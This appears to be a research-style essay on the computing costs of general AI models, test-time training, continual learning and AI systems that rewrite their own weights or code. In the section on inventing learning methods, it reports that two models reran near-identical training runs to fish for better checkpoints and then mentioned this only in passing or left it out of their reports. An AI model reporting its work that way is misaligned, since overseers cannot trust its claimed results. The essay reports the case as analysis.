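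Queen began in a similar way but ended up stronger than its teacher. Bhaskar and colleagues joined Leela's network to a small language model and trained the combination on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of 15,000 chess positions. The combined model recommended many bad or even illegal moves. They then had it analyse the positions after its most promising moves, combine those analyses into a better explanation, and train on that explanation. Over seven rounds its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for Sol. The whole system has 4 billion weights. The general model supplied the form of the explanations, but the chess knowledge came largely from Leela, Stockfish's checks and the repeated search.

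### One training run, many uses

People who expect general models to be more efficient usually argue that many users can share the original training. Luccioni and colleagues report that the original training of BLOOMz-7B took 51,686 kilowatt-hours and the later tuning 7,571. If ten companies each trained such a model from scratch, they would use about 517,000 kilowatt-hours. If they shared the original training and each did its own tuning, they would use about 127,000, or a quarter as much. A general model also suits jobs that come up too rarely to justify building a specialized model, or that have too few examples to train one.

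Each use then adds to the bill:

energy per use = training energy ÷ number of uses + running energy

BLOOMz-7B used about 0.0001 kilowatt-hours per query, so its running energy would equal its training energy after 593 million queries. After 5.9 billion queries, running would have used about ten times as much energy as training. Luccioni and colleagues warn that, for this reason, the savings from shared training can disappear over a model's life.

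In the example of ten companies, sharing saves about 390,000 kilowatt-hours. If a narrow model needed a tenth of the energy per query, the general model's extra energy use would cancel that saving after about 4.3 billion queries in total. The saving would probably disappear sooner, because smaller models also take less energy to train. A translation service that handles a billion requests a day, roughly Luccioni and colleagues' estimate for Google Translate, would reach 4.3 billion in less than a week.

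Estimates of the share of energy used to run models vary widely. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) cites Amazon's figure of nearly 90% over a model's life. Luccioni and colleagues cite a 2022 figure of 60% for Google and a 2021 figure for Meta of about a third, which measures carbon footprint instead of energy. Whichever estimate is closest, training affects the price of an answer but not how long a user waits for it.

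### What AlphaGo Zero showed

The larger dispute is whether one general method can replace many specialised parts. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's chips, while the older version had used 48.

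Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had been arguing with Hanson since 2008 about how AI would develop. Hanson expected progress to come from many specialised tools and slowly accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky thought a few improvements in basic design could matter far more, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. The program had a simpler design than its predecessors and did without centuries of human Go knowledge, yet it played better.

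Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He thought it gave little evidence about how many such tools a machine would need to match people at everything, and he still expected the number to be large.

Hanson's caution was reasonable at the time, because AlphaGo Zero's learning method was general but the network it produced could only play Go. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each game. These programs showed that a general learning method need not produce a slow player, but they were not a test of whether one network could hold many skills without needing more computation to run.

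Language models have since tested that, and the results on breadth favour Yudkowsky. A single network trained by one method can now translate, program and play passable chess, without a separate design for each task. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. Specialised systems are also still much better at chess and cost much less to run for sorting texts.

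Broad models are also getting cheaper to run. On chessbenchllm, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is rated 2178 at its high setting and costs $3.95 per game. Gemini 4 Carbon, released nine months later, is rated 2243 at its medium setting and costs $0.35 per game. The ratings are based on 18 and 13 games respectively, so the newer model may not be stronger, but it plays at roughly the same standard for about an eleventh of the cost.

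## What it costs to learn while working

A more efficient model needs less computing to use the skills it already has, but many jobs also require learning on the spot. An AI assistant at a law firm has to learn who the firm's clients are, what its house style is and what happened at last week's hearing. It can keep all of this in its context, the text it processes with each request, or change some of its weights as it reads. Its developer can also retrain it periodically, adjusting either all the weights or a small add-on set that works alongside them. These methods do the extra computing for learning at different times, and only some of them make the user wait.

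### Keeping everything in the context

For each token in its context, a model stores two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. To process a new token, it calculates a third list, the query, compares it with all the earlier keys, and blends the values whose keys match best. Researchers call this full attention. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the text.

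The store can become larger than the model. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number:

memory per token = 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes

A text of 131,072 tokens (128k) is about as long as a novel. Its store takes up 17.2 gigabytes, while the weights take up 16. For each new token, an A100 chip needs 7.8 milliseconds to read the weights and another 8.4 to read the store, so the top speed for a single user falls from 127 tokens a second to about 61. The work of reading the text also grows faster than its length, because the model compares every token with all the earlier ones. Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the number of comparisons per layer from about half a million to 5 billion.

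Doubling the time per token is tolerable, but a year of experience would slow the model far more. A person who read 10 tokens a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read 72 million tokens. The store for that much text would take up 9.4 terabytes, and reading it at an A100's speed would take 4.6 seconds for every new token, which is slower than a person types. Splitting the work across a hundred chips could raise the speed to about 20 tokens a second, at a hundred times the expense.

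Working assistants avoid this by keeping notes outside the model and loading only the relevant ones. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift towards such external memories and libraries of reusable skills. The store stays small, but the assistant does well only if it finds the right note.

### Storing the text in fast weights

Test-time training puts what the model reads into a set of weights whose size doesn't grow. The model updates these fast weights while it processes its input and leaves the rest frozen. The standard version, as Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, describe it, has two steps for each token:

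1. Update: W_new = W_old − η × (gradient of the error when W_old predicts v from k)
2. Apply: output = the result of passing q through W_new

Here W stands for the fast weights, and k, v and q for the token's key, value and query. The gradient gives the direction of change in the weights that would increase the error, so subtracting it reduces the error. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

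Feng and colleagues use an especially simple update, which multiplies each number in the value by each number in the key, scales the products by η, and adds the results to the fast weights. Suppose the key is (1, 0), the value is (3, 5), η is 0.1, and the fast weights start as a two-by-two grid of zeros. The update puts 0.3 and 0.5 in the first column. A later query of (1, 0) then returns (0.3, 0.5), one-tenth of the value, while a query of (0, 1) returns (0, 0). After ten repetitions of the update, the query of (1, 0) returns the full value. An eleventh would overshoot, because the rule adds the same amount regardless of what the grid already holds.

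### Why models learn in chunks

Under the standard rule, each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced, so the chip can't compute several updates at the same time. An A100 needs 24 milliseconds to move all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model for each update. At one update per token, a text of 131,072 tokens would take 52 minutes.

Suppose the system instead made one update for every 1,024 tokens. The text would need 128 updates, and moving the weights would take about three seconds. Arithmetic would then limit the speed. At 48 billion operations per token, the chip would need at least 20 seconds to read and learn the text, compared with about 7 seconds to read it without learning (both figures leave out the comparisons between tokens). Updating once per chunk therefore reduces the slowdown from several hundredfold to about threefold, even when the system changes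 every weight.

However, the model can't use what it learns from a chunk until the chunk ends. Tandon and colleagues therefore give their model ordinary attention over the most recent 8,000 or so tokens, so it can still use earlier tokens in the current chunk. In their tests, chunks much larger than 1,000 tokens made predictions worse. Smaller ones used the chip inefficiently and made learning unstable, since a single odd token could change the model drastically.

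### In-Place Test-Time Training

In April 2026, Feng and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, designed a method that can be added to existing models. Each layer of a typical language model contains a block of three large matrices, or grids of weights, that processes each token separately. The method freezes the first two and uses the third, the down-projection, as fast weights. It worked best with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens, and the larger size was more efficient.

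Because the update is a plain sum, a chip can calculate the changes for all the chunks in a layer at once and then add them up in order. Each chunk uses only the total from the chunks before it, so the result is the same as if the chip had processed the chunks one by one.

The overhead can be far below threefold because the method needs no backward pass through the network and changes only a few layers. In later tests that follow the same configuration, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, has fast weights in six of its 36 layers. Each down-projection has about 25 million weights, so the updates need roughly 6 × 2 × 25 million = 300 million extra operations per token. The model already needs about 8 billion, so the updates add about 4%, or 5% with the step that prepares the values. Feng and colleagues compared reading speed and peak memory with and without the updates, and call the overhead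 negligible.

Before anyone uses the model, it must be trained once so that it can use the updates. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 20 billion tokens in texts of up to 32k tokens, then on about 15 billion in texts of up to 128k. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, this training would take one A100 about a month at peak speed.

They then tested it on RULER, a set of tasks such as finding planted facts in long texts. At 128k the model scored 77.0, compared with 74.8 for a version with the same extra training but no fast weights. At 64k the scores were 78.7 and 74.3. At 4k the version without fast weights was slightly ahead, at 96.6 to 96.1. Fast weights therefore gave a modest gain at the longer lengths to a model that keeps its full attention and can still look up every token it has read.

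The speed comparison covers reading a prompt, not writing a reply. A single user would probably notice little difference in writing speed, since the chip has to read the down-projections for every token whether or not they have changed. Serving many users is harder. The method also restores the original weights at the start of each document, so what the model learns from one document doesn't help it with the next. It tests whether a model can change its weights quickly, which is only part of learning on the job.

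### Replacing the long context

Tandon and colleagues use fast weights to replace most of the context store. Their method, TTT-E2E, limits attention to a recent window and trains the model to predict the next token on all the text it processes. On an Nvidia H100, a model with 3 billion weights processed a 128k context 2.7 times faster than a full-attention model of the same size, and its predictions were slightly better on average.

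A model that learns while working can be faster than one that doesn't, if learning lets it drop something that takes more computation. TTT-E2E changes weights only in the last quarter of the network, so its backward pass covers only about a quarter of the network, but it still does up to 50% more arithmetic than a windowed model that never learns. In a 24-layer model, updating only one or three layers saved time but left too little capacity to keep up with full attention as texts grew longer. Updating six layers was enough, and updating twelve did no better.

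Where the updates go matters as much as how many weights they change. An earlier variant of Tandon and colleagues' design updated small sets of weights in every layer, while the final version updates larger sets in fewer layers. In a model with 760 million weights, this change gave about five times as much storage that could be updated and cut reading time from 17 to 8.6 milliseconds per thousand tokens.

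TTT-E2E also learns from the text it generates, updating only after each chunk of about 1,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, a chunk takes about 20 seconds to generate. If processing time grew in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times larger than the 760-million-weight one would pause for about 0.9 seconds after each chunk, a delay of around 4%.

The saving comes with a loss of exact memory. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in a text of 128k tokens, the model with full attention found it 99% of the time and TTT-E2E found it 6% of the time. Fast weights store the text in compressed form, which may be enough to continue a story in the right style but not to quote a clause number. Training is also slower on short texts, because the developer has to calculate how each change to the starting weights would affect all the later updates. It took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training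 at 8k tokens, although it was 1.2 times faster at 128k.

### Choosing what to learn

A small overhead matters little if the model learns nothing useful. Later tests of In-Place Test-Time Training were less favourable. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) compared it with the paper's own method, TTT-NTP, on four released models. The table gives average RULER scores for texts of 4k to 32k tokens.

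| Model | As released | Extra training only | In-Place | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place always scored below the released model. For the three larger models, though, the extra training caused most or all of the drop, which appeared even without fast weights. Ouyang and colleagues trained on at most 2 billion tokens, compared with Feng and colleagues' 35 billion, so the table is a fair comparison of the two methods with little training but doesn't refute the original result.

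TTT-NTP stores the model's own internal representation of the next token as each value, whereas In-Place blends information from several neighbouring tokens. Before the model replies, TTT-NTP also solves for the best single change to the fast weights, using up to the last 8,192 tokens of the prompt. Unlike the simple sum, this calculation accounts for what the weights already hold. By a rough count of operations, it adds about a fifth to the arithmetic Llama-3.1-8B does to read those tokens. The software restores the original weights after each answer.

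In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a further problem when they tested In-Place on questions about long chat histories. It barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy, from 33.4% to 33.6%, and reduced Qwen3-4B's from 27.2% to 25.4%. They suspected that the method was learning too much, since it gives every chunk the same weight and most of a chat history is irrelevant to the question. To check, they strengthened the updates from chunks they knew held the answer, which raised Llama's accuracy to 37.8%. Strengthening the updates from irrelevant chunks lowered it to 29.6%.

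Their remedy, Select-TTT, scores each chunk's relevance by how strongly the model's internal state at that point predicts the words of the question. It then learns more from the relevant chunks, and accuracy rose to 37.4% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen. Wu and colleagues call the added computation negligible, but their formula for computation suggests that this depends on the length of the text. Scoring takes about 4.7 billion operations per token for Qwen3-4B, more than half of the 8 billion in an ordinary forward pass. On very long texts, comparisons between tokens account for most of the computation, so scoring is a much smaller share. The method also needs the question before it reads the text, so a model could not use it to study a file before the user asks something.

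Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of update in *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*. For each question, their system trains a small set of added weights for 16 steps and then discards them. Training on random passages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 40.4% to 38.9%, while training on passages picked by a stronger model that had been given the answer raised it to 45.9%.

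In practice no one has the answer in advance, so Zhu and colleagues have the model itself copy up to eight passages that seem relevant. On texts of 64k to 128k, this raised accuracy from 30.7% to 35.3%. The user waits while the model reads the text, copies the passages, trains on them and answers. On shorter texts, choosing passages made the system slower than training on random ones. At 128k, choosing passages was the fastest of the methods that reprocess the text during training. Random passages fall halfway through the document on average, and the system has to process everything before them.

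These systems do have to learn before they can finish a task, as the argument for a large slowdown requires. But they spend much of the extra time deciding what to learn, and a person preparing for a hearing also has to decide which pages to study.

### A 28-fold slowdown and a 35% one

The time that learning adds depends heavily on the method. *Black-Box Continual Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that adapt while they classify images. CoTTA, an established method that sends gradients back through the network, added 2,736% to the unadapted model's running time, so it took about 28 times as long. The paper's own method, BETA, added 34.7%. BETA leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only the lists of numbers that represent each category, about 50,000 numbers in all. It makes at most one update per batch of images, and skips the update if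 no image in the batch gives a confident prediction.

The choice would greatly affect a machine that started out 50 times faster than a person. If everything it did slowed down 28-fold, it would be less than twice as fast as a person. With BETA's overhead, it would still be 37 times faster. CoTTA shows that real software can have an overhead large enough to erase most of the machine's advantage, but BETA shows that this isn't necessary, at least for sorting images.

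However, adapting during use improved BETA's accuracy only slightly. Over a sequence of ten image collections, it raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 72.5% and final accuracy from 85.3% to 85.4%. BETA did most of its learning in training sessions between collections, when no user was waiting.

### When every user has different weights

Batching saves less when each user's model learns separately, and how much less depends on how many weights are personal.

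An add-on set keeps the personal part small. The usual kind, called LoRA, leaves a matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, beside it:

output = W × input + B × (A × input)

A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W has about 16.8 million weights, while a user's two add-on matrices, each 16 numbers wide, have about 131,000 in total. The chip can apply W to the whole batch at once and then add each user's small correction. Some serving programs already combine requests with different add-on matrices this way.

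The table assumes that 64 people use Llama-3.1-8B at once and that the only limit is memory speed, which is 2,039 gigabytes a second on an A100. Each number takes two bytes, and texts are short except in the last row. The add-on set is 16 wide and covers all the large matrices. The fast weights are the down-projections of six layers.

| What each user has separately | Memory per user | Data read for each round of tokens | Tokens a second per user |
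|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 16 GB | 127 |
| An add-on set (42 million weights) | 0.08 GB | 21 GB | 95 |
| Fast weights (352 million) | 0.7 GB | 60 GB | 34 |
| A complete copy of the model | 16 GB | 1,024 GB | 2 |
| A context of 128k tokens | 17.2 GB | 1,116 GB | 2 |

Personal add-on sets reduce each user's speed by a quarter, and personal fast weights reduce it by almost three-quarters. Real systems would slow down more, because chips handle many small multiplications less efficiently than a few big ones. Giving each user a complete copy of the model would make generation about 64 times slower at one chip's bandwidth, and the 64 copies would need 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If all 13 chips read at once, each user could get about 26 tokens a second.

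So personal weights need not make anyone wait very long, but they can multiply the hardware bill. As the last row shows, a novel-length context takes up slightly more memory than a private copy of the whole model, and companies already sell access to models with contexts that long. If an add-on set could hold the useful part of such a context, personal learning would make the service cheaper. TTT-E2E's poor exact recall suggests that an add-on set could replace only some of the context.

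### Lasting changes and forgetting

Most methods that change weights during use discard the changes after a document or an answer. Hou and colleagues treat persistence as the dividing line, since extra computation that improves one answer usually leaves the system unchanged. Lasting learning still depends mainly on separate training sessions. If a firm's staff produced 100 million tokens of records a day, one A100 could train an 8-billion-weight model on a day's records in a little over four hours at peak speed, or perhaps ten hours at a realistic speed. Until that session ended, the model could use information about the day's events only if someone put it in the model's context.

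If a model keeps the changes, its old skills can deteriorate sharply, because new training alters the weights they depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and discarding the changes avoids it. A survey by Hou and colleagues describes a study of models with 1 to 7 billion weights in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as developers trained the models on further instructions. Within that range, larger models forgot more. Other researchers in the survey found that in some apparent losses, the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Freezing the lower layers largely prevents this.

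The most common remedy is replay, which mixes old training material into the new. Ibrahim and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, trained models of up to 10 billion weights on new text. They added a small share of the original text and temporarily raised the learning rate, which kept the damage to old abilities close to negligible.

The amount of old text a model must replay affects whether its learning overhead grows with breadth. If old text makes up a fixed 5% of every session, the overhead stays at about 5% however many skills the model has, although each skill gets less practice as the number rises. If every old skill instead needed a million tokens of practice in each session, a lesson of 100 million tokens would grow to 1.1 billion for a model with 1,000 skills and to 10.1 billion for one with 10,000. Growth like that could eventually erase a speed advantage if work had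 to wait for each session. The small share of old text used by Ibrahim and colleagues is evidence for the first case, though they tested a few large changes of material, not thousands of small lessons.

BETA stores a rough statistical description of the images it has seen in each category, then replays artificial examples generated from that description instead of the original data. This raised final accuracy over the ten collections from 78.4% to 85.3%, much more than adaptation during use did. Storage grows with the number of categories, but the descriptions of 1,000 categories take up only about 16 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can produce 100 descriptions in less than five seconds.

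Developers can also keep old and new knowledge apart. Tandon and colleagues pair each block that their model updates with a second, frozen block to preserve what the model learned in training. Separate sets of add-on weights protect the original knowledge more fully, since removing a set restores the original model exactly. But the system then has to choose the right set for each task, and what it learns in one set doesn't help with tasks that use another.

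### How many examples a machine needs

People who doubt that human-level AI will arrive soon often raise a different objection, that machines need far more examples than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, first imitated a large collection of human games, then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against versions of itself before it reached the top league. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of practice. On these figures, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much experience.

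This matters for speed because learning time is the number of examples multiplied by the time each one takes. A machine that gets through examples 50 times faster than a person, but needs 2,500 times as many, takes 50 times longer to learn. No improvement in the update step would fix that. The objection also applies to skill. StarCraft players keep inventing new strategies, but AlphaStar's weights stayed fixed while it played against them. Some of the best players suspected that it stopped climbing the rankings because its opponents met it often enough to work out its habits.

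Parallel practice solves part of this problem. Ten thousand copies of a game, each running at 60 times normal speed, would produce 60,000 years of play in about five weeks. But a company can't run ten thousand copies of a courtroom or a difficult client, so parallel practice works best for tasks that a computer can simulate or check, such as games, mathematics and programming.

AlphaStar's total measures the practice needed to build its skill, not the practice a trained system needs to learn something new. Like the recurrent network of Hochreiter and colleagues, language models need a vast amount of training but can then learn quickly from a few examples. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the ARC-AGI-3 levels it completed. It is therefore no longer true that AI always needs thousands of times more experience than people to learn within a task.

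The objection is stronger for learning that lasts. The gains from changing weights during use are mostly a few percentage points, depend on picking the right passages, and in most of these systems are lost when the model finishes the document. A trainee lawyer might learn a partner's preferences from 20 marked-up letters and remember them for years. A model can apply the same 20 letters at once if they are in its context. But if it needed 2,500 times as many to change its weights reliably, the firm would have to supply 50,000 letters, and would run out of them long before it ran out of computing time.

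## What it costs a system to rewrite its own weights or code

Test-time training and similar methods change a model's weights by a fixed rule. People choose the rule, the weights it covers and the size of each step, and the software applies the rule to whatever text arrives. A system can also choose its own changes by examining its failures, rewriting the weights or lines of code that seem responsible, and keeping the new versions only if they work better. Finding a good change this way takes computation that a fixed rule avoids, but one good change might improve the system more than thousands of automatic ones.

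How much this slows the system depends on when it does the extra work. A model that rereads and corrects every draft does extra work for every answer. A model that changes itself and keeps the change does the work once, and all its later answers share the cost, as they share the cost of training. If the change makes each answer cheaper, it eventually pays for itself:

answers needed = cost of the change ÷ saving per answer

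If a change takes an hour of computer time to find and saves two seconds of computer time on each reply, it recovers that hour after 1,800 replies. A service handling a million requests a day would reach that number in under three minutes. If the change instead added two seconds to each reply, it would never recover the hour, although better answers might justify it.

### A model that edits its own weights

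In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights and asked it to improve at mathematics. The model first received its own graded answers to practice problems. At each turn it could write code that read or replaced weights, run itself on problems with and without its changes, or inspect its internal states. The software blocked any code that calculated gradients or ran a training method, so the model had to work out every change by reasoning.

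Each session allowed 200 code runs and 20 tests or inspections of the model. Fan and colleagues call each test or inspection a forward pass, but in the main series of sessions a single one could produce up to 128 complete answers. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours on one graphics processor.

The model's main weakness was that it often failed to end its answers. Nearly all the practice answers it finished were right, but on new problems about a third of its answers reached the 16,384-token limit. One answer repeated a sentence 549 times. In the eighth session, the model raised one setting by 0.5 in all 48 of its linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of storing every token. According to the model's own explanation, this made old information fade faster, so its reasoning got stuck less often. Accuracy on 490 problems it had never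 seen rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. In three it found nothing worth keeping, and in two it gave up its edit after a final check on reserved problems. The other three sessions produced edits that scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, in that order. Every session started from the original weights, although Fan and colleagues describe this as a model that keeps getting better. If the sessions had run in the opposite order, accuracy would have fallen with each replacement. The results show that several independent attempts can produce a good edit, but not that one edit makes the next easier to find.

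Smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and about 90% of its code failed. The 4-billion model solved no problems in any test of its edits, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. That is plausible, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, while the largest had ten across two series.

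An easier task shows how much a repair depends on finding the cause. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model, which then solved nothing. The undamaged model compared the largest weight in each matrix with a typical one and found the damaged matrix, where the ratio was 1,397. It capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which brought accuracy back to 33%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55%, close to the original 58.5%, so the unnecessary changes lost much of the benefit.

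### Whether the edit made the model faster

An edit of this kind adds no work per token, because the new weights replace old ones of the same number. It may also reduce the number of tokens. After the eighth session's edit, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Fan and colleagues do not report the average length of an answer, so the saving has to rest on an assumption. Suppose that each rescued answer stops halfway to the limit, after 8,192 tokens, and that other answers keep their usual length:

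saving per answer = 7.5% × 8,192 = about 614 tokens

At 50 tokens a second, a rescued answer would arrive nearly three minutes sooner, and the average answer about 12 seconds sooner. Even if the average length did not change, the model would still use about 10% fewer tokens for each correct answer, because more of its answers are right. So in this case, self-modification probably made the model somewhat faster.

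The limits on each session give an upper estimate of how much computing the edit took. The table shows the most tokens the model could have written in its tests and replies. The last row adds the researchers' final tests, in which the original model and three edited versions each gave 3,920 answers.

| What counts as the cost | Tokens written, at most | Answers needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| The eighth session alone | 15 million | 24,000 |
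| All eight sessions | 118 million | 192,000 |
| All eight sessions and the final tests | 375 million | 610,000 |

Counting all eight sessions is fairer, since nobody knew in advance which would succeed. Even the largest total is less than a day's work for a service that gives a million similar answers a day. But a person who asked 20 such questions a day would need 26 years to save as much computing as the eight sessions alone used, so an edit made for one user would have to use much less computing or save much more.

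### Changing only after a proof

A machine could try to prove that a change will help instead of testing it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring statements inspired it.

The machine starts with two programs that share its time. One does the machine's ordinary work. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the time each operation takes and what counts as success. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more success than continuing to search for a better one.

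Such a proof can include a calculation of whether a change makes up for the time it takes. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine with a 100-year life that spends 10 years building faster hardware. If its success depends on how much work it does, the new hardware needs to be only about 11% faster to make up for those 10 years.

Finding the proof is the hard part. Hutter's algorithm tries every possible proof in order of length, while Schmidhuber's machine tries short programs that generate proofs. Schmidhuber's machine divides its time among these programs as Levin's universal search does, so longer programs get much smaller shares. In a language with ten instructions, each ten-instruction program gets one ten-billionth of the time. If the right program needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the search takes about 10 trillion steps, or almost three hours at a billion steps a second.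 If the program has 20 instructions and needs the same number of steps, the search takes about three million years.

If the machine spent half its time searching for proofs, it would do its ordinary work at half speed, even if a proof took millions of years to find. The danger is that it would run at half speed for as long as it operated and never find an improvement. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine with limited time and memory cannot benefit from an improvement it can't prove within those limits. Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine.

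### Agents that rewrite their code and test it

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used experiments instead of proofs to judge changes to an AI system. They argue that most such changes can't, in practice, be proven to help. For example, a new testing tool might improve a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model learned to work.

Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. The model's weights stay frozen, and the agent rewrites the program around it. Each round has four steps:

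1. The software picks an earlier version from an archive, favouring versions that scored well and have few descendants.
2. That version studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code.
3. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, and those that pass this stage attempt 50 more.
4. The archive keeps every new version that can still edit code, even if its score fell.

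After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Keeping the weaker versions helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents. Progress slowed early when the original agent, rather than the improved agents, made all the changes, so better agents seem to make better changes.

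A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one version on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing all 80 versions in full would have cost about $28,000. Rejecting weak versions after 10 tasks reduced that cost, but testing probably still accounted for most of the spending.

Some of the changes also make every later task more expensive. The improved agents edit files more precisely, which can save work, but they also make several attempts at each task and have a model choose the best one. Suppose the final agent solves 30 more tasks in every 100 than the first one, each solved task is worth $50, and the extra attempts cost $3 per task. The owner gains $12 per task and recovers the $22,000 after about 1,830 tasks. If a solved task were worth only $10, the extra attempts would use up the whole gain and the owner would never recover the money.

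The improved code can remain useful after the model it was written for is replaced. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the improved one 59.5%. An owner who upgrades the model can therefore spread the $22,000 cost over more tasks.

Papers on other systems report larger gains or higher scores. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that an agent called SICA improved from 17% to 53% on 50 SWE-bench problems in 15 rounds. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent learn from its attempts at several tasks at once, or from another agent's attempt at the same task, so each test supplies more information. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a score of 78.3% on a 60-task subset. That doesn't show that its method is better than Zhang and colleagues', because it used a newer language model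 and different tasks.

Much of this work is meant to reduce the cost of testing. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites the "substantial cost" of testing every agent in full, and runs the complete benchmark only on the best two. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* scores proposed changes before running them. This could save money if the scores predict the results well, but inaccurate scores would mean discarding good changes untested.

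### Inventing a better way to learn

The changes so far improve how a system works, but a system could also try to improve how it learns. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this by Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a training task and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each, worth thousands of dollars. The models had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

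On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The gains were this small even though each model had about a thousand times as much processor time as one of Fan and colleagues' three-hour sessions, so inventing a general learning method seems far harder than fixing a visible fault.

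The models' reports also made their results harder to check. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5's notes describe the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing and Sol's left them out. A person therefore had to examine every claimed improvement. If a system accepted such results automatically, it could spend thousands of dollars on a change that did nothing and then build on it.

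Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during their training, but neither fully matched it. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt after several bad results. The test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Their result is good evidence that such inventions were still difficult for AI systems in autumn 2026, but weak evidence that they will remain so.

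### Making, finding and checking a change

Making a change takes little computing. Fan and colleagues' best edit adds the same number to one setting in 48 layers, which takes a computer almost no time. Finding a good change takes much more computing, mainly because it requires many rounds of checking. When Fan and colleagues allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens in an early session, the model ran out of time after 7 of its 20 tests and inspections and withdrew its edit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it used all 20 and found an edit that helped slightly.

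However, checks that use little compute can mislead. Before submission, the edits from the first and eighth sessions each scored 2.5 points above the original model on the reserved problems, with a standard error of 1.2 points. In the final tests, their gains were 0.5 and 6.6 points, respectively. Those tests also allowed longer answers, so the difference may not be due to chance alone.

Small improvements are especially expensive to confirm, because halving the random error takes about four times as many answers:

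answers needed ∝ 1 ÷ (size of the improvement)²

The check before submission used 512 answers from each version of the model, roughly enough to detect a true gain of 2.4 points, or two standard errors. Detecting a gain of 0.6 points would take 16 times as many, or about 8,200 answers from each version. A system that has already found its large improvements will therefore need more computation to check each of the small ones that remain.

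A system with more skills needs more testing after each edit, since a change that helps with mathematics might harm translation. The check before submission could use up to 4.2 million tokens. Repeating it for 1,000 skills would take up to 4.2 billion, and at a saving of 614 tokens per answer, the edit would recover those tokens only after about 7 million answers. The computation needed for self-modification could therefore grow with generality. But the tests for different skills can run at the same time, so with enough hardware they need not take longer than a single test.

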